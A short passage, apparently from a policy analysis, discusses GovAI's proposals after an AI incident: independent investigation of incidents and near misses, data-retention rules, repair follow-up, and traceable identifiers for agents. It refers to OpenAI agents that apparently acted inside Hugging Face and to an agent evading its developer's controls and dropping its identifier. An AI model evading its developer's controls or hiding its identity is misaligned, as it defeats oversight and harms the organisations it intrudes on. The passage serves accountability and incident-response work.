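GovAI's other proposals mostly concern the full record. It wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must keep, and follow-up to make sure developers make their repairs. An independent investigator could have examined the weeks before 7 July, which METR and Redwood did not.

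GovAI also asks for more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. If the agents inside Hugging Face had carried an identifier traceable to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have phoned the company by 13 July, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests a week earlier. But an agent evading its developer's controls may not keep its identifier, so the developer would still need good enough logs to check whether the agent was its own when a duty officer called.
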